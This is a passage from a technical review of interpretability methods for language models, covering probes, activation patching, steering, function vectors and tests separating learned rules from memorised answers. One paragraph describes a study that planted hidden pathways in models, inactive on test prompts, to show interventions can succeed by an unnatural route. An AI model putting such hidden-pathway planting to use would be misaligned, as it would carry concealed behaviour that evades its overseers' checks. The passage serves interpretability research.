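In the four-point example, a linear probe can decode the verdict only if the hidden states depart from the square. Even when the verdict is decodable, the model may not have computed it for a particular use. Interpretability researchers have debated this online, starting with the claim that language models linearly represent the XOR of almost any two features they represent, even if the combination has no obvious use.

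There are two main arguments against the claim. One is that a model would have to represent far too much. If XORs count as features, they can be combined in turn, so *N* features would produce about 2ᴺ combinations. The other is that probes often generalise better than the claim predicts. Suppose a redness probe is trained only on small objects. "Red" and "red XOR large" then have identical labels, and if the two signals are equally strong, the probe will rely on both equally. On large objects, the second signal reverses and cancels the first, so accuracy should fall to 50 per cent, but probes often keep working when an irrelevant feature changes.

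The experiments nevertheless supported the claim, at least for pairs of features. One test gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". A probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement either began with "Alice" or was negated, but not both. A model has no obvious need for this combination. However, an informal attempt to repeat the result with other features in another model reached only 75 per cent accuracy, so the strength of the effect may vary.

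The most plausible way to reconcile these findings is that accidental combinations are usually weak. If a model processes "Alice" slightly differently in negated sentences, the four points no longer form a perfect square, and a probe can exploit even a small departure if it is systematic. Combinations of three or more features would be weaker still, which avoids the exponential growth. A redness probe would still generalise because it would mostly follow the stronger signal for red. Another suggestion is that early layers compute many combinations because later layers might use some of them. In either case, a probe can decode a combination that the model never uses.

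This weakens one inference from crossed designs. A verdict that a linear probe can decode under two opposite rules might be only a by-product of processing the rule and the item. The same applies to Jayabahu's secret bit.

A useful control is to train a second probe on the same hidden states to predict a combination that doesn't affect the answer, such as the XOR of the rule and the object's size. If this probe does as well as the verdict probe, being able to decode the verdict is weak evidence that the model computed it. A stricter test adds a third rule, "accept if large", and scores the original verdict probe on it without retraining, using objects balanced for colour and shape. The probe should still work if it reads a general "accept" signal, but there is no reason to expect this if it reads an accidental mixture of colour and the original rule cues. Even if the signal transfers, the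 model may not use it to answer, and testing this requires changing the signal and checking whether the answer changes.

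## Changing the signal to see whether the model uses it

Researchers usually change an internal signal by patching or by steering. In *activation patching*, they run the model on a donor prompt and save its activity at some layer and token. They then run the model on a recipient prompt, overwrite the activity at the matching place with the saved copy, and let the model finish. In *steering*, they add a vector to the recipient's hidden state:

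*h* ← *h* + *s* · *v*

The number *s* sets the strength of the steering. To steer towards the colour rule, researchers usually set *v* to the average hidden state under the colour rule minus the average under the shape rule, for the same objects. In the decomposition of a crossed design, this is *α*(colour) − *α*(shape), so it still includes any difference caused by the instruction's wording.

### What a new rule signal should change

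Suppose a model is applying the shape rule and a researcher replaces one of its internal signals. If the model uses that signal in the expected way, its verdicts should change as follows:

| Object | Shape rule, no intervention | Rule signal set to "colour" | Verdict signal set to "accept" | Colour signal set to "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red round | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Red square | reject | accept | accept | reject |
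| Blue round | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| Blue square | reject | reject | accept | reject |

The new rule signal changes the verdicts on both types of conflict item, in opposite directions, and doesn't affect the other objects. The new verdict signal pushes every object towards "accept". Both interventions turn "reject" into "accept" for red squares, so red squares alone can't distinguish them. Blue rounds and blue squares can, because the rule signal changes blue rounds to "reject" and leaves blue squares as they were, while the verdict signal pushes both towards "accept".

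An average over conflict items can also mislead. Setting the verdict to "accept" gives the colour rule's answer for every red square and for no blue round item. The average is 50 per cent, which might look like a rule swap that half worked. Reporting the two types separately avoids this confusion.

Patching requires a careful choice of donor, because the saved activity may contain more than the rule. If the donor is a red square under the colour rule, its activity may carry both the rule and the verdict "accept", and either could change the model's verdict on the recipient, a red square under the shape rule, from "reject" to "accept". A better donor is a blue square under the colour rule, which the model also rejects. If the patch transfers only the rule, the model should now accept the red square, whereas copying the donor's verdict or colour would still produce "reject".

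Some recipients should also be new to the model, because it could respond to a new rule signal on a familiar object by retrieving a different stored answer.

The intervention also has to come before the model combines the rule with the object. Once the model has computed the verdict, replacing the rule signal may have no effect, even if a probe can still read that signal.

### Swapping roles in ABA and ABB sequences

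Li and Webb (2026) ran a test much like this one in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, using small networks they trained from scratch on two rules. Each prompt contains a complete three-token example and the first two tokens of another. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. After "cat dog cat oil pig" the answer is "oil", and after "cat dog dog oil pig" it is "pig". The actual tokens are meaningless and normally change from prompt to prompt. The two rules give different answers to every query, so all the items are conflict items.

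The third token of the example reveals the rule, but an effect of the word itself could be mistaken for an effect of its role. Li and Webb therefore patched between prompts with the same third token, such as "dog cat dog" and "cat dog dog", where the final "dog" has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. The effect on the answer was concentrated in an early layer, where three attention heads (components that move information between token positions) accounted for it. From the third token, these heads attended mainly to the earlier token that it repeated.

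They also ran a cross-rule test at the last token of the query. The query always used the same two tokens, in either order, and a probe trained under one rule learned whether a particular one of them was the correct answer. Under the other rule, that token's role and its correctness point in opposite directions:

| Layers | Probe follows the token's role | Probe follows the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
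| 0–4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7–11 | 0% | 100% |

Li and Webb conclude that early layers represent roles abstractly and later layers represent the answer. The evidence that later layers represent the answer is good, but the evidence for abstract roles is weaker because the last token of the query always has role B. With only two possible tokens, a probe can decode both roles from the identity of that token alone.

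The intervention is better evidence about roles. Let *e*(A) be the average hidden state at the third token of the example in 1,000 ABA prompts, and *e*(B) the average in 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. To swap the role in a new ABA prompt, they changed the hidden state at the third token:

*h* ← *h* − *e*(A) + *e*(B)

They did this at every layer at once, and in the opposite direction for ABB prompts. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the model then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. The test prompts use new tokens, so a fixed vector can't supply the answer directly. In the transformer, the changed position also comes before the query, so the activity there can't contain a judgement about the query.

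The flip rate depended strongly on the training data:

| What varied in training | Less varied | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | Near 0% when all were tied | 98% when none were |
| Vocabulary size | 0% with 50 tokens | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

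The second row shows the central result. When every token is tied to a role, half the vocabulary appears only as A and half only as B. A model can then learn that certain tokens in third place go with a certain answer, without comparing the third token with the first two. In-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on new prompts that keep these ties, stayed near its maximum at every level, but the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to near zero. A model can evidently reach high accuracy on new prompts without the representation that this intervention measures.

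A *reversed-role test* checks the same thing through behaviour. It keeps the rules but swaps the two halves of the vocabulary, so tokens seen only as A now appear as B and vice versa. A model that applies the rule should be unaffected. Models with a vocabulary of 100 and all tokens tied failed the test, but models with larger vocabularies passed at every level.

However, according to their appendix, Li and Webb measured these flip rates on reversed-role prompts. This was sensible, because on ordinary prompts with every token tied, the swap could change the answer simply by making an A-only token look like a B-only one. But it means the high accuracy and low flip rates come from different prompts, and a flip is hard to interpret if the model was failing before the intervention. The vocabulary experiment doesn't have this problem. With 100 tokens and no ties, models solved new prompts but had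 a flip rate of 5 per cent.

Those flip rates were measured when accuracy first reached 95 per cent. In models with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply with further training, long after accuracy had levelled off. The flip rate also depended on model size. With 50 tokens, it was zero for a 12-layer model and 96.2 per cent for a 2-layer model when accuracy converged. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

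The architecture mattered less. A network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs. But it has no separate hidden state for each position, so the argument that the change comes before the query doesn't apply to it.

### Installing a rule in a pretrained model

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested the same two rules on language models pretrained on ordinary text. The recipient prompt was the start of a sequence, such as "oil pig", with no examples of either rule. Gemma 2-2B completed it according to ABA 1 per cent of the time and ABB 8 per cent of the time.

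Wessel then patched in the outputs of 16 attention heads from donor prompts that ended with the same two-token query as the recipient prompt but began with ten examples. With an ABA donor, the model gave the ABA answer 56 per cent of the time, and with an ABB donor it gave the ABB answer 73 per cent of the time. The recipient prompt was identical in both cases, so the patch must have determined the answer. But because the donors shared the query and nine of the 16 heads were "retrieval" heads, which fetch the answer token, the patch might have included the answer itself.

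To separate the rule from the specific tokens, Wessel patched only the seven heads that seem to apply the rule, using donors with entirely different tokens. Llama 3.1-8B gave the ABA answer 36 per cent of the time, against 39 per cent when donor and recipient shared tokens. In Gemma, the patch kept about 73 per cent of its effect on ABA, and in Qwen 3-4B about half of its effect on ABB. These heads therefore carry a rule signal that works for new items, but in two of the three models it is mixed with something specific to the tokens.

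A *function vector* condenses such a signal into one vector that can be added to other prompts. Eric Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. They found the attention heads that matter most for a task demonstrated in the prompt, averaged each head's output over many such prompts, and added up the averages. Adding the sum to a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. Wessel's version raised ABA accuracy in Gemma from 1 to 86 per cent. When Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13 per cent, so the vector supplies the rule, but the rest of the model is needed to apply it.

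### Rules tied to the form of the answer

If a function vector represents a task in general, its direction should not depend on how the prompt presents the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (*Causality ≠ Invariance*, 2026) tested this with seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals. They presented each relation as English word pairs, as word pairs in another language and as multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, function vectors from word pairs were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions.

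They then selected heads by a different method, measuring how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. They chose the heads whose outputs were more alike when two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format. The sum of those heads' outputs is a *concept vector*. In all four models tested, none of the five best heads for function vectors was among the five best for concept vectors, and the top 20 of each had at most four heads in common.

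To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues gave models prompts that mixed three examples of a relation with two of translation into French. Left alone, the models tended to translate. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the opposite, "sweet", a probability of only 2 per cent. The table shows the token whose probability rose most, in percentage points, after adding an antonym vector:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
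|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | Start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors had the larger effect when the source and target prompts had the same format, but when the formats differed, they also carried over the source's language or punctuation. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. They did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests rather than introduce one.

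Patching between formats again identified function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models' most abstract representations are largely separate from what drives their behaviour. But the patching test detects heads that can restore a task after its examples have been scrambled, so it would miss heads that only strengthen a task already present.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, reach a more sceptical conclusion. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of one task and replaced some of its hidden states with those from prompts for another task. A probe at the last example could identify the task with 100 per cent accuracy, but replacing the hidden state there never made the model switch tasks at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the hidden states at all the example answers at layer 8 produced up to 94 per cent transfer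 to the other task.

Transfer still failed for most pairs of tasks, and averaged 16.7 per cent when every token of the examples was replaced. Small changes in the form of the answer also blocked transfer between versions of the same task. Putting words in capitals didn't transfer to a version that added a full stop, and counting letters didn't transfer between answers written as "5" and "five". Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model encodes templates for the output rather than an abstract task identity.

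Part of this may be a side effect of how they patched. They averaged the donors' activity position by position, so a longer answer could put the replacement activity on the wrong tokens. This would explain why repeating a word transferred perfectly to a task with two repetitions but not at all to one with three or four. The explanation is less convincing for "5" and "five", which probably have the same number of tokens.

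Results on sentiment are also hard to explain with a strict template account. Activity from prompts that label words "positive" or "negative" transferred to prompts that use "good" and "bad" 100 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of the time in reverse. With "+" and "−" as labels, transfer was 25 to 55 per cent. The signal is evidently more general than one pair of answer words, but still depends on the kind of answer. Experiments with the coloured objects should therefore take a rule vector from prompts with "accept" and "reject" and test it on prompts that call for "yes" and "no", or for a full sentence.

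The wording of the question seems to matter less. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks, each worded eight ways. The antonym wordings, for example, included "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". In Llama 3.1-8B, antonym vectors scored 0.738 on the wording they came from and 0.744 on the others. The expected answer to a given question was the same word in every wording, so this doesn't conflict with the evidence that function vectors depend on the form of the answer.

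### When decoding and steering disagree

Cheng and Zhang's single-position result shows decoding without control, but it depends on the prompt being patched. Each prompt they patched contained five examples of its own task, so the other examples could still supply the original task after one replacement. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, patched prompts that had no examples. A single hidden state, taken from the colon just before the answer, was then often enough to make the model perform the task. Hidden states from most other punctuation and formatting tokens were not enough, although probes could identify the task at all of them.

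The best direction for a probe can also be a poor direction for steering. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.1-70B separated states that precede code from states that precede reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering with the probe's direction left average tool use at 1.235, while steering at the same strength with the difference between the two groups' average states reduced it to 0.235. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also reports that the best direction for probing a concept isn't the best one for steering it in any model it tests.

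For example, suppose changing the rule shifts one number in the hidden state by 10 and another by 1. Among prompts with the same rule, the first number has a standard deviation of 10 and the second 0.1. An ideal linear probe weights each number by its shift divided by its variance, which gives 0.1 and 100, so it relies almost entirely on the second. The difference between the average hidden states under the two rules is (10, 1), which lies mostly along the first. If later layers use the first number, moving the hidden state along the probe's direction will hardly affect them.

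Nadaf reports the opposite pattern, where steering works but decoding fails. Nadaf decoded answers with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Steering and decoding both worked in 58 of 72 combinations of task and model, while only steering worked in ten and only decoding in three. For capital cities in Llama 3.1-8B, steering reached an accuracy of 0.88, but the correct token was among the lens's top ten for at most 5.6 per cent of prompts. A small nonlinear probe, checked against a control task, recovered the answer in five of the ten steering-only cases.

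These results concern whether the answer can be decoded, not whether the rule can. A vector that makes the model name capitals doesn't have to contain "Paris", just as a colour-rule signal doesn't have to contain "accept". Nadaf similarly argues that function vectors carry instructions for a computation.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's prediction for the next token. Even after steering, the correct token for capitals was in the top ten at most 7.8 per cent of the time. But the steering score counts a correct answer anywhere in the next five tokens, so the model was probably giving the capital slightly later, or in a form that the lens score didn't count.

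### What a failed intervention leaves open

A failed intervention shows only that one change, made at one place and strength, didn't alter the answer. The model may have used the signal earlier or kept copies elsewhere. An average vector can also fail because the model encodes the rule in a different direction for each item, as in the orthogonal arrangement of four points. A low flip rate is therefore evidence against a shared role signal, but it doesn't show that the model has no rule.

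Opposing effects can also cancel out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied models that infer a labelling rule from four examples. Some heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. In a model with 410 million parameters, removing the supporting heads lowered the correct label's score relative to the wrong one's by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it, so a researcher who tested only the combined group would have concluded that these heads didn't matter.

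### Success by an unnatural route

A successful intervention shows that the altered state can change the answer. To infer that the model normally works this way, a researcher must also assume that the model could have reached that state by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often break this assumption. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle although both original states are within it.

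Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary prompts, and this pathway may happen to produce the expected answer. High steering strengths increase this risk. Wessel multiplied the function vector by 25, and Li and Webb's role swap adds a difference at every layer. These differences probably accumulate as each layer passes its state to the next.

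Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then used a method that searches for the direction whose replacement best produces a desired answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when single neurons left their normal range as a pathway switched on. Checking how far the altered state lay from its nearest natural neighbours didn't help to identify these successes, because on this task they tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did.

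In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions, including patching and steering with average differences, seemed to rely on neurons outside their normal range. However, the same check missed almost all of the planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual. The result therefore rules out one kind of false success on these tasks, but not every kind.

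For the coloured objects, the items where the rules agree help reveal unintended effects. If a colour-rule vector is so strong that it disrupts the model or pushes it towards "accept", the verdicts on blue squares should change too. A vector of the same length in a random direction tests whether any large push would have the same effect, and a vector for a third rule, such as "accept if large", tests whether the effect is specific to colour.

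*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) used controls of this kind and fixed the criteria in advance. The experiment took the difference in hidden state between two operations on one set of symbols, such as "next" and "previous" for the numbers 0 to 15, and added it to the hidden state for a prompt about another set. A model asked for the letter after "i" should then shift from "j" towards "h". The effect had to be larger than that of 32 random vectors of the same length and of a change taken from the wrong operation. Of 36 candidate transfers, only the "next"-to-"previous" change from numbers to letters passed on both datasets. Most of the others weren't tested with the intervention on both datasets because the model couldn't do the underlying tasks reliably enough, so they aren't evidence that the operations fail to transfer.

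## Checking whether the model already knows the answers

If the model's verdicts change to match a changed rule signal, the model can evidently use that signal. But on items it has seen before, it may still retrieve an answer stored in pretraining or fine-tuning. Controls on the probe don't detect this. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

### Searching the training data and using newer items

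Researchers can search a model's training data for the test items only if its developers have published that data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates". These are training items that differ in wording from a test item but share its logic, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They first found the training texts most similar in meaning to each test item, then had a language model judge whether these were duplicates.

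The study searched only 1 per cent of the pretraining data, along with all the post-training data, and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76 per cent of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers' usual filters mostly look for shared strings of text, and none of those tested removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. A string search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that an item is new.

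Finding a duplicate doesn't show that the model remembers the answer either. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the problems in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose from 66 per cent to about 88 on the copied half and 87 on the other. Remembered answers can't explain the gain on the other half, so the model must have learned something about this kind of problem. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied half and only 2.4 on the other, which looks much more like memory.

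Items written after the model's training data end can't have exact copies in those data. Unpublished items are safer still. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models could tell human from AI writing, using chat messages that students wrote for the study and articles from a local newspaper that apparently had no digital edition. A new item can still have an older semantic duplicate. The coloured objects are easy to invent, but only the name is new in a sentence like "Tavo is a small red square".

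### Rewriting an item so that its answer changes

Suppose a model was trained on "Tavo is a small red square" with the label "accept". If the researcher changes "red" to "blue", a model that applies the colour rule will reject Tavo, while one that relies on the name will still accept it.

The drop in accuracy can give an estimate of how much the model relies on memory. Let *m* be the share of items that it answers from memory, and *a* its accuracy when it applies the rule to the rest:

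accuracy on original items = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*

accuracy on rewritten items = (1 − *m*)*a*

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the test items and applies the rule to the rest with accuracy *a*. If a word in each item is changed so that the correct answer changes, and the memorised items still trigger their old answers, accuracy falls by *m*. When *m* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.9, it falls from 93 to 63 per cent. If the changed word prevents the model from recalling the old answer and it applies the rule instead, accuracy falls only to 90 per cent. A small drop therefore shows that the model can apply the rule, but not that it did so on the original items.

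In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found a case where the old answer did carry over. They pretrained matched language models with and without test items inserted into the training text. One test was WinoGrande, in which a model chooses between two words to fill a blank, and a small change to the sentence can reverse the correct choice. Models trained on one version of a sentence did worse on its counterpart than on entirely new sentences, which a simple failure to remember would not explain.

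Evidence from logic puzzles is less clear. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles where the solver works out from clues which attributes belong together, such as who lives in which house. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of its test set in Olmo 3's post-training data, an error that the developers have since fixed. They then fine-tuned the model on half of the puzzles, either unchanged or altered in ways meant to preserve the logic:

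| Training puzzles | Accuracy on the half used | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| Paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| Shuffled, with categories substituted | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| All three changes | 28.0% | 28.4% |

Only the exact copies helped much, as expected if the model was recalling text. But exact copies also helped on the other half, where the fine-tuning gave the model no answers to recall. Many of those puzzles were already in the model's earlier training data, and the altered puzzles came with altered worked solutions, which may have been less useful for the test. A cleaner experiment would change a clue in the test puzzle to make the original solution wrong, as with Tavo's colour.

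### Training models with and without the item

The most direct check is to train some models on an item and others without it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the *counterfactual memorisation* of an item *x* as

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*)] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*′), *x*)]

Here *A* is the training procedure, *S* is a random subset of the data that contains *x*, *S*′ is one that doesn't, and *M* measures the trained model's performance on *x*. E is the average over subsets and training randomness. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the same definition with accuracy as *M*.

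For example, a researcher could train 40 models under the colour rule, each on a random half of the 200 objects. Suppose Tavo and Brill each appear in the training data of 20 models. The text describes Brill as "cerulean", an uncommon word for a shade of blue.

| Object | Correct, in training | Correct, left out | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavo, red | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
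| Brill, cerulean | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 |

Tavo's score comes from a difference of one model, so it could easily be chance. Brill's score is large. The models may have stored "Brill, reject", or they may have learned from Brill that cerulean is a kind of blue, which would help them apply the rule to other objects. Testing a new cerulean object would distinguish between these explanations.

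A score near zero doesn't rule out memory either. A model may have stored "Tavo, accept" and also be able to work out that answer from the rule, in which case removing Tavo doesn't change accuracy. The researcher also has to leave out every paraphrase of Tavo's description.

The same 40 models provide scores for all 200 objects, but the method still takes a lot of computation. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the original experiments used 400 models. The texts with the highest scores tended to be unconventional, such as tables or passages in capitals. *TRAP* (2026) notes that a single pair of models, one with the item and one without, gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. With Brill's accuracies, a single pair would show no difference about 45 per cent of the time. One pair is therefore more useful for estimating an average over many items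 than for judging a single item.

Wei and colleagues made this approach practical for pretraining by randomly assigning each test item between 0 and 256 copies, which lets researchers compare items with and without copies within one model. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. The same number of copies generally had less effect in models trained on 500 billion tokens. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not retained them. So even an exact match in the training data doesn't show that the finished model has retained the answer.

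Unlike the fine-tuning on MuSR, these insertions rarely improved accuracy on other items from the same test. One likely reason is that the MuSR examples included worked reasoning, which can teach a method, while most of the inserted items gave only an answer.

### A twin trained on random labels

Memory from fine-tuning is easier to study because the researcher controls the labels. In a *random-label arm*, two copies of a model train on the same 200 objects. One gets the colour-rule labels, and the other gets those labels shuffled among the objects, which keeps the number of accepts the same but leaves no rule that fits. Both copies can learn to reproduce all 200 of their labels, but the second can do so only by memorising them. If a signal looks the same in both copies, the colour-rule training did not create it. The signal might instead show that the object is familiar, or that the prompt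 calls for one of two answers.

The twin trained on random labels also keeps whatever the model learned before fine-tuning. If the model could already follow the instruction "accept if red", the twin may retain a signal for that rule even if it no longer uses it. The comparison is therefore most conclusive for a rule the model could learn only from the fine-tuning data, such as an arbitrary rule tied to an invented persona.

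The twins should differ only in their labels. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) gives every control the same prompts, answer words, number and order of examples, and amount of training. One control uses the labels the original model would have chosen, which shows the effect of further training when the labels add no new information.

The control model trained on random labels also has to learn those labels. In *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025), a model trained on shuffled labels for relations between concepts classified at chance and showed no clear grouping in its hidden states, unlike the model trained on the true labels. Chance accuracy doesn't show whether the control had memorised anything. If it hadn't, the comparison is between a model that learned its task and one that didn't, which is little help in telling a learned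 rule from memorised answers.

Laubrock ran a larger version with OLMo 2 7B, training each copy on the same 20,000 conversations. Most copies were also trained on about 2,000 judgements of whether a German news text was written by a human or an AI. The labels were correct in one condition and random in another. The scores below are *d*′, which measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of text. Zero is chance, and a negative score means the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

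| Test texts | Answers after correct labels | Answers after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Student chats | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Probes detected authorship about equally well in both. For the local newspaper, they scored between 2.93 and 3.14 in every condition examined, compared with 3.14 before fine-tuning. The model therefore already represented authorship, and only the correct labels taught it to use this information in its answers.

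The negative score on chats suggests that the model learned what distinguishes AI from human *news*, not authorship in general. Laubrock tested this by training a probe on news in the original model and applying it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with the answers of the models trained on random labels.

Fine-tuning on random labels also changed the hidden states where the model forms its answer, though less than fine-tuning on correct labels did. A change there is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a rule. The models went through the judgements only once and probably memorised few of the random labels, so this control mainly accounts for practice with the question and the answer words. Testing the effect of memorised labels would require training both twins until they reproduced all their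 labels.

### A few labels that break the rule

In an *exception arm*, a few items get the wrong label and the rest keep the correct one. Suppose the colour rule is to accept red objects, but Tavo and four other red objects are labelled "reject". A model that reproduces all 200 training labels must have made exceptions for those five. The arm is meant to test whether the model still works out "accept" for Tavo before overriding it.

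In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small transformers from scratch on four-digit addition, where 5 per cent of the training sums had wrong answers. At first the models answered close to 100 per cent of these mislabelled sums correctly, and only later did they memorise the wrong answers.

After memorisation, the correct answer could still be read from inside the network. Du and colleagues used the logit lens to read the first digit of the sum from intermediate hidden states. At layer 2, the lens gave the correct digit for about 50 per cent of the exceptions and the memorised digit for about 10 per cent. By layer 3, it gave the correct digit for about 0 per cent and the memorised digit for about 100 per cent. Du and colleagues did not use a trained probe for this test because it could have predicted the first digit of a sum from the first digits of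 the two numbers.

With the coloured objects, a probe that reads "accept" for Tavo may likewise be detecting only redness. Choosing the exceptions from the conflict items under both rules would avoid this problem.

The models also seemed to use the rule's intermediate steps to retrieve the exceptions. In a second task, they answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which normally requires identifying the mentor first. Recalling a memorised wrong answer doesn't require this step, but removing the mentor's identity from the hidden states still made that answer less likely. The effect was smaller than on ordinary questions.

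Networks can learn a rule despite far more exceptions than this. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Even when 80 per cent of the training labels were wrong, wide networks contained a nearly perfect solution that was not apparent from their outputs. Liu and Lu recovered it by treating each neuron's weights as a mixture of waves and keeping only the strongest frequency. The remaining frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

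The rule was probably in the trained networks' weights rather than supplied by the filter. The filter's design relied on a known solution to this kind of addition, but the filter selects a frequency and doesn't set the phases of the waves. Those phases already had the relationship that the solution requires. For a task without a known solution, a researcher wouldn't know what to filter for.

The two studies found different orders of learning. In Liu and Lu's networks, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the correct ones, so stopping training early is not a reliable way to get a model that has learned the rule but none of the exceptions.

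### When rule and memory share components

These results support an objection to asking whether a model has learned a rule or memorised answers. It can do both, using many of the same components. In Du and colleagues' second task, most of the components needed for new questions were also needed for the memorised exceptions. When Liu and Lu tried to divide their networks into generalising and memorising neurons, they recovered much less of the rule than they did by filtering every neuron.

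A model can use separate circuits for memorised and new processes. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traced such circuits in small transformers that predict random sequences. In the circuit that works for new processes, the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what followed them. In the memorising circuit, this layer pools information from the whole sequence to identify which training process produced the sequence. The circuits do share a step, in which the first attention layer looks at the preceding symbol.

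Interventions are harder to interpret when the rule and memorised answers share components. If disabling part of the rule's circuit changes the verdict on Tavo, the model may have been applying the rule or retrieving a memorised answer through the same components. Exceptions are useful because the rule and the memory give different answers, so the verdict indicates which one determined it. The evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to large pretrained models.

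### Label names with a familiar meaning

A model can also carry over a label's usual meaning from pretraining. Suppose a researcher defines "red" as the label for blue objects and "blue" as the label for red ones. A model that follows the definition will score 100 per cent, one that relies on the usual meanings will score 0, and one that guesses will score about 50. The same conflict arises when a content policy defines a word more narrowly than ordinary usage does.

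Most tests of this kind swap the labels in the examples without stating a new definition. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, up to eight examples with swapped sentiment labels. Without examples, the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B gave the usual label for about 90 per cent of film reviews. After eight examples, it followed the swapped labels on about 52 per cent. The examples had an effect, but the model didn't adopt the new rule consistently.

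Krishna Kumar concludes that prompting cannot override the meanings of labels in models of this size. This is hard to judge from the prompts, because they still included an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which conflicted with the examples. A fairer test would state the new definition or use a neutral instruction.

Eight examples may also be too few. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed many more examples to swap sentiment labels on financial news than to adopt a persona. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), even models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters improved on swapped labels with more examples. The findings are compatible because improvement is a weaker result than a complete swap. None of these findings sets a limit for the much larger models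 now in use.

### Labels taken from the model's own hidden states

Swapped labels still divide the items in a familiar way, such as into positive and negative. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) instead based the labels on the model's own hidden states. They recorded a hidden state *h* for each sentence, chose a direction *w*, and gave the sentence the label 1 if *w* · *h* was positive and 0 otherwise. The model then saw sentences with their labels and had to predict the label of a new sentence. It is very unlikely to have learned these labels in pretraining, because they depend on its own hidden states.

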